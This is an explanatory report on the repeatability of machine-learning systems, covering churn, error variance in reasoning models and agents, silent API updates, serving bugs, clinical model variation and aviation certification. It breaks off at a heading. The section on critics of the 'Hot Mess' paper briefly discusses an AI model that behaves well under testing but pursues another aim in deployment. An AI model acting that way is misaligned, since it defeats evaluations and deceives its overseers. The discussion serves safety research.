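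Fixing the starting weights is a less reliable way to reduce churn. It did not help Summers and Dinneen's image network, where churn stayed at 10.6% when only the order of the pictures varied. According to Jordan, *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* found that it does reduce churn, while another team found that the order of the data matters more than the starting weights. Shared starting weights probably help most when training is short.

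Two other proposals are harder to compare because Summers and Dinneen's table of remedies has no figures for them. One is to replace the creased functions inside a network with smooth ones, as the theory of convex problems suggests. The other is *distillation*, which trains the new model to match the old model's outputs as well as the labels. Jiang and colleagues list it among the established ways to reduce churn. Distillation suits a product that receives regular updates because it directly reduces the differences between successive versions, but the new model will tend to keep some of the old one's mistakes.

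## Experiments on repeated runs of reasoning models and agents

Asking a trained language model the same question 30 times takes much less computation than training it again, so researchers have measured variance in large models' answers much more thoroughly than variance between training runs. They have found that the longer a model works on a task, the less consistent its failures become, and that two models with similar average success can differ greatly in how often they succeed on every attempt at a task.

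### Two systems that are right 90% of the time

Suppose two systems each complete 90% of a long list of tasks. One has a 90% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The other always completes the same 90% of the tasks and always fails the rest.

The bias-variance decomposition tells them apart. The model stays fixed here, and only the random events of each run change. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and measure the squared distance from 1. If a system completes a task with probability *p*, its average score on that task is *p*, which gives

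squared bias = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), total error = 1 − p

The erratic system has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09 on every task. The steady system has no variance. Its squared bias is 0 on nine tasks out of ten and 1 on the tenth, for an average of 0.1.

*Error-incoherence* is the fraction of the total error that comes from variance. When each attempt at a task can only succeed or fail, it is also the chance that retrying the same task after a randomly chosen failure would succeed. Researchers who test agents (programs in which a model takes actions with software tools) often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* succeed.

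| Measure | Erratic system | Steady system |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Squared bias | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 90% | 0% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Over 99.99% | 90% |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 43% | 90% |

The 43% is 0.9 to the eighth power. A programmer with good automatic tests would prefer the erratic system, because rerunning it will soon produce code that passes. A bank that lets a system send payments gets only one attempt at each, so it would do better with the steady system, provided it can identify the tasks that system fails and give them to someone else.

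### Thirty answers to every question

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured error-incoherence in language models. They did the work in the summer of 2025, using models from that year. Three were commercial (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini), and the others were open Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. All reason at length before answering.

The models answered multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU). They also fixed bugs in real software on SWE-bench, a benchmark that checks each fix with automated tests, and answered questions about their own attitudes, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question or task.

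For the science and knowledge questions, the 30 samples came from ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three answers for each. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changing the prompt and not from repeating it. The commercial models also gave a probability for each option, so the researchers used a decomposition designed for probabilities:

average error = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)]

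D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The right answer is *y*, the probabilities from one run are *f*, and f̄ is a kind of average over all runs. The first term corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance. The SWE-bench calculation compares the list of tests that each repair passed with a perfect list, as in the 90% example.

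In the version of the measure that uses squared error, a model that picked one of four options at random would have an error-incoherence of 50%, not 100%, because its average answer is also far from the right one.

### Longer work, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence was higher on questions with longer average reasoning, for all the tasks and commercial models. In software repair, where they counted actions instead of words, o3-mini started with the lowest error-incoherence and had the steepest rise. For a given length, Qwen3 models of every size had nearly the same error-incoherence, although the larger ones were more accurate. In one of the most variable cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every repeat of a question about being disconnected.

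Harder questions usually get longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain the whole pattern. To test this, the researchers split each question's samples at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. They found the same when they split the software repairs by number of actions.

By contrast, giving models a larger reasoning budget, which tells them to reason for longer, raised accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suggest that models with a larger budget go back and correct more of their mistakes, but the commercial developers don't publish how their budgets work.

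Accumulating mistakes are a plausible reason that long runs vary more, though the experiments did not test the cause. If a task takes 50 independent steps and each has a 99% chance of success, the run succeeds about 61% of the time, and the failures occur at different steps. Real steps may not be independent. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence of independence, and cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

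### Larger models

The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models made more consistent errors on the easiest questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest, although the trend for the hardest was noisy. Bias fell with model size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

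They also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As network size increased, the networks finished closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct target before they learned to reach it reliably.

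These networks always chose the most likely token, so the variance in this experiment comes from their different starting points. A second run from the same starting point would follow the same path, apart from any rounding differences. The result is a good example of variance in a deterministic system but weak evidence about how much a large model's answers change when someone repeats a question.

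The researchers drew 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of answers in a group, and the bias stayed the same. For the erratic system, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.09 to 0.01, so error-incoherence would fall from 90% to 50%. This works for answers but rarely for actions, because averaging over several runs can't undo an action already taken in one of them, such as deleting a file.

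### What the critics said

In the debate about the dangers of advanced AI, Hägele and colleagues took these results as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents, which resemble errors of variance, than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, which produces errors of bias.

RobertM, a forum writer, disputed this in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One of his objections is that incoherence is measured as a share of error, so it can rise while total error falls. If the erratic system's accuracy improved from 90% to 99% on every task, it would fail a tenth as often, but its error-incoherence would rise from 90% to 99%. He also points out that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent.

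Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, agreed about the broken model but replied that the measure is meant to describe what kind of errors a system makes, not how many. In his view, a powerful model whose rare errors are nearly all variance is safer than one whose errors are consistent, because any wrong goals it pursued would differ between copies and over time. Both men are right about the arithmetic, so error-incoherence means little unless the error rate is reported with it.

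The argument was partly about the word "incoherence", which *The Hot Mess of AI* used for its measure in the abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference. Several readers took it to mean muddled thinking or a lack of stable aims. In a reply, the paper's side conceded that the term had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Neither version of the paper measures whether the errors within a single long answer are consistent with each other.

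RobertM also thinks the abstract described the effect of model size selectively. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly only in the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three kinds of evidence show a clear rise in incoherence with intelligence. But one of those is the experiment with tiny networks, and the other is a survey in which a few people ranked animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and coherence. Neither provides much evidence about large language models. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship as inconsistent, which fits the data better, and call the effect of length the most robust finding.

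Harder tasks lead to more mistakes, but variance doesn't have to account for a larger share of the error, so the finding is less obvious than some readers thought. On a pass-or-fail task that a model completes 10% of the time, error-incoherence is only 10%, and on a task beyond the model's abilities it is zero. The rise with length therefore shows that models could have avoided many of their failures on the longer tasks on another attempt.

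The comparison within each question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't establish that longer reasoning causes the variation. It could, because a short argument may be able to support only one or two of the options, while a long one can make a plausible case for any of them. But a random slip at the start could also produce both the length and the odd answer. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that wrong chains of reasoning are much longer than right ones, mostly because the model makes an error early and then builds on it at length, a pattern it calls an epistemic spiral. The similar accuracy of the two halves counts against early slips as a full explanation.

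Another objection is that varied behaviour can serve a single goal. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose moves at random, each with probability one third, and a measure that compared moves would class it as highly incoherent. The objection has less force for the software tasks, because the researchers compared test results, so two different repairs that pass the same tests add no variance.

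The critics' most serious worry is a model that behaves well in tests but pursues another aim in use. Sohl-Dickstein counts such deception as bias because it consistently leads to one unwanted outcome. That is fair, but a test can reveal the bias only if the unwanted behaviour appears during it, so even thirty repeats would not expose a model that behaves well under test conditions.

### Twelve measures for agents

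Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to measure how dependably agents work. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

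| Group | What the measures cover | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Ran each task five times |
| Robustness | Faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Injected faults, altered the tools and paraphrased each task five ways |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and a score that combines them | Asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
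| Safety | Broken rules and the severity of the harm | Had another model check the record of each run |

They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so for those models most of the variation between runs should come from rounding and server load. Their formula for the consistency of outcomes is

C = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all the runs end the same way and close to 0 if they split evenly. With unlimited runs, the steady system would score 1 and the erratic system 0.64. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so the figure is no use without the success rate.

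With only five runs, agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task, its true consistency score is 0, but four or even all five runs often have the same outcome by chance, which raises the expected score to 0.2. By the same calculation, the erratic system would score about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, while overall reliability (the average of consistency, predictability and robustness) improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on the research tasks. Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied a lot, especially on the research tasks.

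Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. Smaller models may also score well because failing every time counts as perfect consistency. The researchers give this second explanation for the models that became more consistent as the research tasks got harder.

Predictability improved in one respect, as recent models, especially the Claude family, state confidence levels that match their average success fairly well. But confidence can match success on average without being lower on the tasks a model fails. The ability to distinguish those tasks from the ones it completes, called discrimination, improved on the airline tasks but not noticeably on the research tasks, where it got worse for some of the newest models.

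Both 90% systems are well calibrated if they report 90% confidence every time. The steady system could in principle do much better by reporting full confidence on the tasks it always completes and none on the others. The erratic system can't do this because its failures don't depend on the task, although it might still detect a mistake after making it.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, but they note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also agree that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time, and they let users leave out measures that don't suit their purpose.

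Their results cover only one software set-up for each benchmark, and other set-ups could produce different outcomes. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that any claim about an agent should name the whole installation, including its tools, its permissions and the version of its model.

### Estimating all-of-k success

It is hard to measure whether an agent will succeed every time. Suppose it completes a task in *c* of *n* trials. The standard estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial succeeded:

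pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent with eight successes in ten trials. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 2.2%.

The formula is right on average, although its estimate of 2.2% is far below 16.8%, the chance that an agent with a true success rate of 80% succeeds eight times in a row. For such an agent, ten trials produce ten successes 11% of the time, for an estimate of 100%, and nine successes 27% of the time, for an estimate of 20%. Otherwise the estimate is 2.2% or zero. These estimates average 16.8%, but a single task's estimate is usually far from that. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) derives exact formulas for this uncertainty and for how it carries over to an average across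 many tasks. To estimate the chance of eight successes in a row reliably, a tester needs many tasks, or many more than ten trials of each.

### Models of late 2026

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks, an unusually large number of repeats. Several models solved far more tasks at least once than they solved in all 20 runs.

| Model | At least one success in 20 | Twenty successes in 20 (estimated) |
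|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

The estimates in the last column raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still adds to the estimate. GPT-5.2 actually completed 44 tasks (8.7%) on all 20 runs. It failed 77 tasks every time, but these account for only about 28% of its failed runs. The rest were on tasks it completed at least once.

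Two newer models were much steadier. Claude Opus 5 had the highest estimated rate of 20 successes in a row, at 47.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 46.9%. Astra ranked only fifth for average success, at 58.3%. If it had a 58.3% chance on every task, it would almost never succeed 20 times in a row, so most of its successes must have been on tasks it completes nearly every time. This makes it more like the steady system than the erratic one.

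*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) reports a similar contrast on difficult programming tasks. Each model attempted each task five times and could earn partial credit.

| Measure | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 36 | 47 |
| Tasks with full credit on all five runs | 15 | 9 |
| Average standard deviation within a task | 7.3 points | 13.6 points |

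A user who can check several attempts would get more from Opus 5.5, while one who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 varied most within tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Yet its overall benchmark score was the most stable, changing by only about 0.4 from run to run, because the variations on individual tasks cancelled out.

Repeatability also depends on the kind of decision. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each data analysis task and sorted the tasks into "go", "divert" and "stop". GLM-5.3-Flash made every decision correctly on all three attempts in 31% of the "go" tasks and on at least one attempt in 54%. It was less reliable on the "stop" tasks, whereas Claude Sonnet 5 was steadier on "stop" than on "go". On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right, and GLM-5.3-Flash failed every attempt.

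### Consistent and still wrong

A developer can remove answer variance without making a model more accurate. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another, and always gives the same wrong answer when it errs. Its accuracy is 50% and its error-incoherence is 48%. If the developer makes it always give its most common answer to each question, it will always be right on the first and always wrong on the second. Its accuracy is still 50%, but its error-incoherence is zero. Fixing the seed also reduces error-incoherence to zero and, averaged over possible seeds, leaves accuracy unchanged. In either case, a user who gets a wrong answer will get the same one every time they repeat the question.

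Reasoning may make a model's remaining errors more uniform. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measures how often a model's wrong answers to the same problem coincide. On a standard set of mathematics problems, they coincided more than 45% of the time for the reasoning models and less than 45% for the others. For one model with 32 billion weights, the rate was 30% with reasoning switched off. Switching off reasoning also lowered that model's accuracy on a harder competition from 76% to 23%. Reasoning seems to remove many scattered mistakes and leave more of the repeated ones.

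This is compatible with the findings of Hägele and colleagues, who compared long reasoning with shorter reasoning rather than with no reasoning. But it is a problem for anyone who treats agreement between repeated answers as a sign that the answers are right.

Changing the question can also cause errors that repeated runs won't reveal. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which 38 models attempted 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam in five separate waves. Adding an irrelevant passage to a task lowered accuracy, but the answers stayed consistent from wave to wave and the explanations still read well. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as the others, but the two groups differed in how repeatable their wrong answers were.

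## Observations of deployed systems

In a laboratory, researchers can hold a model fixed while they repeat a question, or hold the data fixed while they retrain. Once a system is deployed, its users, model and serving software may all change in the same week. Records from deployed systems show that repeatability does fail in practice, and often where it fails, but seldom why, because usually only the company that runs a system can separate the causes.

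### Retrained advertising models

Companies that sell online advertising use models to predict how likely a user is to click on each ad, and those predictions help decide which ads appear. They retrain these models constantly, and a new model with similar accuracy may still make different predictions. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a model that is right 90% of the time and a replacement that is right 91% of the time. The churn, meaning the share of predictions that change, is 1% if the new model keeps every right answer of the old one and 19% if their errors never overlap.

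In *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations*, Shamir and Lin (2022) compared pairs of Google advertising models trained with the same settings and data. They measured the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities as a share of their average, so click predictions of 2.0% and 2.4% differ by 18%. The average difference was 17% in one production system and 20% in another, and it doesn't shrink with more training data.

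In the first system, averaging three networks lowered the difference to 12%. Replacing the creased functions inside a single network with smooth ones lowered it to 7.5%, with no loss of accuracy compared with the three networks. The same replacement halved the difference to 10% in the second system, but in a content recommendation system it produced only a 6% reduction in the rate at which recommendations swapped.

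The cause is clearer here than in most deployed systems because the paired models shared their data and settings. The remaining source of difference was the randomness of training across many machines, which the non-smooth activation functions evidently amplified. Shamir and Lin rule out deterministic training as a remedy because their data sets are too large.

These differences can mislead engineers as well as users. A new model may do well in a live trial, then do worse when engineers retrain it for the full launch. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) notes that comparing two versions often means paying people to label the cases on which they disagree. *On the Factory Floor* (2022), about Google's advertising models, distinguishes differences in predictions on fixed data from their effects on the whole system. These effects can grow because the ads a model shows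 determine which clicks it learns from next. According to *Anti-Distillation* (2020), two models that learn this way can diverge greatly.

### Language models behind an unchanged name

A company that builds a product on a commercial language model sends its requests to a named service, or endpoint, and the provider decides which model answers. Providers openly change which model some of these names refer to. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months, through ten documented releases of the model behind it.

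The best-known early study, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March 2023 with their behaviour in June, and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) says these changes came without a new version name, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) says the study compared openly different versions. If so, the study shows that updates change behaviour, not that a fixed version drifted.

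Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes at 189 endpoints. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x", asked for one token, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely candidates. Because these probabilities fluctuate with server load, they compared the average of 24 requests with the average of the next 24. They reported a change only if the gap was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

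The study found 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. It found none on 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it could miss a slow drift because it compares only neighbouring days.

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested a dated version of GPT-4.1 with the same 5,400 requests in September 2025, in September 2026, and again five weeks later in October 2026. Each request asked the model to decide how much to invest in a startup. The pitch was the same in every request, while the founder's name and university varied. The table gives the effect of each detail on the investment, in standard deviations.

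| Founder's detail | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite rather than ordinary university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French rather than white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese rather than US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Female rather than male | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini tested changed over the year by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). But no single effect passed the strictest test, and the 2025 records don't include the name of the model that actually answered. The cause is unknown, though OpenAI warns in its documentation that changes to its infrastructure, a few times a year, can alter the output of an unchanged model. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes for OpenAI, but their monitoring ended in 2025 and ignored small shifts, so the two findings are compatible.

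Two measurements are a weak basis for a claim about drift. In the same audit, the effect of an elite university on GPT-5.6 Sol's decisions rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Over the next five weeks it fell from an average of 0.34 to 0.17, but because it had already varied so much within one run, Facchini treats the fall as instability rather than drift. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) has even weaker evidence, a function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced infrastructure change was the cause, but ordinary variation between answers could produce the same result.

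Records sometimes narrow down what changed in a deployed system. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes tests of a Claude model under an identifier whose weights Anthropic promises not to update. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs, and later it did so in all of them. One component of the measured bias halved while a closely related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change.

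### Faults in the serving software

A provider can trace such changes much further, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows. In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing raised the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had many bad answers while others had none. About 30% of users of Claude Code, a programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

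The second bug came from a faulty setting on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question.

The third bug affected the step that picks the next token. To save time, the chips used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and an error in the compiler (the software that translates programs into a chip's instructions) sometimes made the results completely wrong. This happened only with certain batch sizes, and also depended on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were on. Unlike a rounding difference, the bug could discard a token that was clearly the most likely. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

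Anthropic had run benchmarks and released the changes to small groups first. The tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the mix of three bugs on several types of hardware looked like random variation.

A second set of faults, in March and April 2026, didn't involve the model or its servers at all. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the product:

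- On March 4, developers lowered the default amount of reasoning, and users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent.
- On March 26, they tried to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the model kept forgetting why it had done things.
- On April 16, they added an instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

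Developers who called the same models directly saw none of this. The same weights therefore behaved differently depending on the product around them.

### One sepsis model in four health systems

In hospitals, the problem is that patients and staff differ from place to place. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, sells a model that every 15 minutes scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the model's second version through 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025.

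The main measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It ranged from 0.82 at the University of Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could alert at 37. With each hospital's threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 17% of Michigan's patients without sepsis would trigger a false alarm, compared with 4% at MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore get very different results.

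Wong and colleagues suggest several causes but can't separate them. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis on arrival, and worse in specialist centres with more complicated cases. Its scores are also unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they get one. Each health system had also tuned the model on its own past patients, so the models differed as well as the hospitals. Tuning probably doesn't explain all the variation, because the older version, which ran silently, varied even more, from 0.65 to 0.84.

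The alerts may also have affected the data. The researchers identified infections partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and a doctor who sees an alert may order both, which would make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests that the effect was small.

A model's measured performance can depend more on how it is evaluated than on which hospital uses it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated an AUROC of 0.86 for the same Epic model when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score separately.

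A model's performance doesn't always change over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two hospitals from 2018 to 2021. Average AUROCs were between 90% and 98%, and their standard deviations from year to year were at most half a percentage point, although the period included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. But the AUROC doesn't depend on how common a condition is. At one hospital, the share of patients with kidney injury rose from 14.6% to 17.6%, which could change the number of alerts and the share that are correct without affecting the AUROC.

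### Cases that nobody reports

Published incidents are a poor guide to how often systems fail. A company has to notice a fault, find its cause and decide to publish the findings, and few people write about a system that behaved as usual. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. Six of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined have terms that restrict benchmarking or competing uses, which may discourage outsiders from testing their models.

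Chauvin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by recording every endpoint they monitored, whether or not it changed. But they could include only endpoints that return probabilities, about a quarter of those on the large marketplace they surveyed. The rate they found might not hold for the rest.

### What pinning a version fixes

The simplest precaution is to *pin* a model, which means requesting a specific dated version instead of a general name. This protects a customer from planned replacements, like those of the models behind the name "deepseek-chat", but the systems around the model can still change. Facchini found that even Anthropic, whose promise about pinned models had the fewest restrictions, excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings from that promise.

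A deployed model can give different answers to the same input even when its version is fixed. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested two versions of Claude Sonnet as judges of other models' answers. On one benchmark, 5.2% of one version's verdicts and 3.6% of the other's changed when the same version judged the same answers again.

Customers usually have to trust that they are getting the version they asked for. None of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering them was the one used in the provider's published safety tests. One hosting company, Replicate, identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a customer can later request the same files.

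Pinned model versions also expire. Of the four models that Facchini tested in September 2025, three were no longer available in the same way a year later. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice. OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model when their own policies required six. Google kept accepting requests for "gemini-3.7-flash", but from October 8, 2026 it sent them to version 3.8. A company that runs an open model on its own computers avoids these problems but has to maintain the software itself.

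### Fixed tests and replay

A regression test runs stored cases through each new version and compares the results. *RADE* (2026) proposes counting the share of requests for which the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to refusing. Engineers then inspect those requests, since some changes will be improvements. The count misses cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one, because both are answers. A fixed set of cases also can't reveal problems with kinds of requests it doesn't contain.

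How small a fault a test can detect depends on how much the answers vary. *Zap* (2018) describes a system that predicted the behaviour of website visitors and retrained its models every week. Before each release, the system ran stored cases through the live service and required the outputs to match the values computed in training exactly. Such a check can catch even a tiny serving fault, but it doesn't measure how good the new model is.

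Without deterministic serving, tests of a language model are much worse at detecting small faults. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 500 test questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Anthropic's routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests, which would be about four of the 500. Even if it had made all four answers wrong, the average score would have fallen by only about 0.6 points. A tester could find a fault of this size only by running many more questions or by checking which server had handled each one.

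Replay helps after something has gone wrong if someone kept the right records. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts the speed of computing jobs and retrains every night on about 750,000 recent ones. Each night's model is saved in a numbered file that is not changed afterwards, but the company eventually deletes old files, after which nobody can reproduce those predictions. For users of commercial models, a saved prompt, a seed and a temperature of zero are no help if the provider has replaced the model. Facchini had kept the exact 2025 prompts but not the name of the model that answered them, and by 2026 OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to show it.

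### Staged release and drift alarms

A staged release gives a new version to a few users first, which limits the damage from a serious fault. *LAVA* (2024), about a system that assigns virtual machines to computers in data centres, recommends releasing a model together with the program that uses it, so that both go through the same careful tests. But small trials can miss faults that depend on heavy traffic or unusual use. Anthropic's routing error became serious only after the load changed, and the bug in Claude Code appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. After the second incident, Anthropic added longer trial periods and more gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable.

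Drift alarms watch a system after its release. *The Dice Roll Method* names two common statistics. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as last month's and this month's risk scores. The Population Stability Index compares the shares of cases in each category:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the new share in category *i* and qᵢ is the old one. If a sepsis model used to flag 10% of patients and now flags 20%, the index rises from 0 to about 0.08. If it still flags 10% but has started to pick the wrong patients, the index stays at zero. An alarm can also go off when nothing is wrong, for instance because a hospital has opened a new ward.

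Checking whether the predictions are still right requires comparing them with outcomes. *AEGIS*, a proposed monitoring system for medical models, combines a drift alarm with a fixed set of 4,067 patients whose outcomes are known, and rejects an update that detects fewer than 65% of the sepsis cases among them. Its developers demonstrated it on a public data set, not in a working hospital. The fixed set can show that a model has got worse on patients like those in it, but a hospital whose patients have changed also needs recent outcomes, which may take days or weeks to arrive.

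## What safety regulators accept as evidence of repeatability

Aviation authorities want evidence of repeatability before the first flight, whereas hospitals and online services often discover that a model's behaviour has changed only after the change has affected somebody. EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, lists possible forms of that evidence for systems that assist people or work alongside them. The list is not yet law, and EASA describes its suggestions for meeting each objective as "anticipated" means of compliance, but it can already refer to them when it assesses individual projects.

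### From a V to a W

Aircraft software engineers normally follow a V-shaped process. On the way down they turn requirements into a design and the design into code, and on the way up they test each level against the requirement it came from. This works because somebody can point to the code that fulfils a given requirement, which nobody can do for a network with 100 million weights. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a learned model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it.

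EASA and Daedalean therefore added a second V, which makes the process W-shaped. Developers first collect data, decide how to train the model and how to judge the result, train it, and test it on data not used in training. Then they convert it for the flight computer and test it again. Cima and colleagues consider the second round of tests fundamental, because guarantees obtained on the training computers may not hold on the flight computer.

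Six of EASA's objectives relate most directly to repeatability. In their codes, LM marks objectives for the learning process, and SL stands for supervised learning (learning from labelled examples).

| Objective | What the applicant should provide | What happens again, or changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM-02 | Acceptable levels of bias, variance, stability and robustness | Depends on the measure |
| LM-04 | A bound on how much worse the model may do in use than in development | New data from the same source |
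| LM-07-SL | A model family chosen with the bias-variance tradeoff in mind, and evidence that training is repeatable | Training, but EASA doesn't specify what stays fixed |
| LM-08 | Measurements showing that bias and variance meet the requirements | Unclear |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | Training data, starting weights, training settings |
| LM-12 | Tests of the trained model's stability | Small changes in the input |

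Under LM-02, applicants set the levels as part of planning the training. EASA gives no numbers, because the right levels depend on the use. Setting the levels before training matters because a team that has already trained ten detectors and found that they disagree on 5% of images can easily persuade itself that 5% is acceptable.

### The argument from complexity

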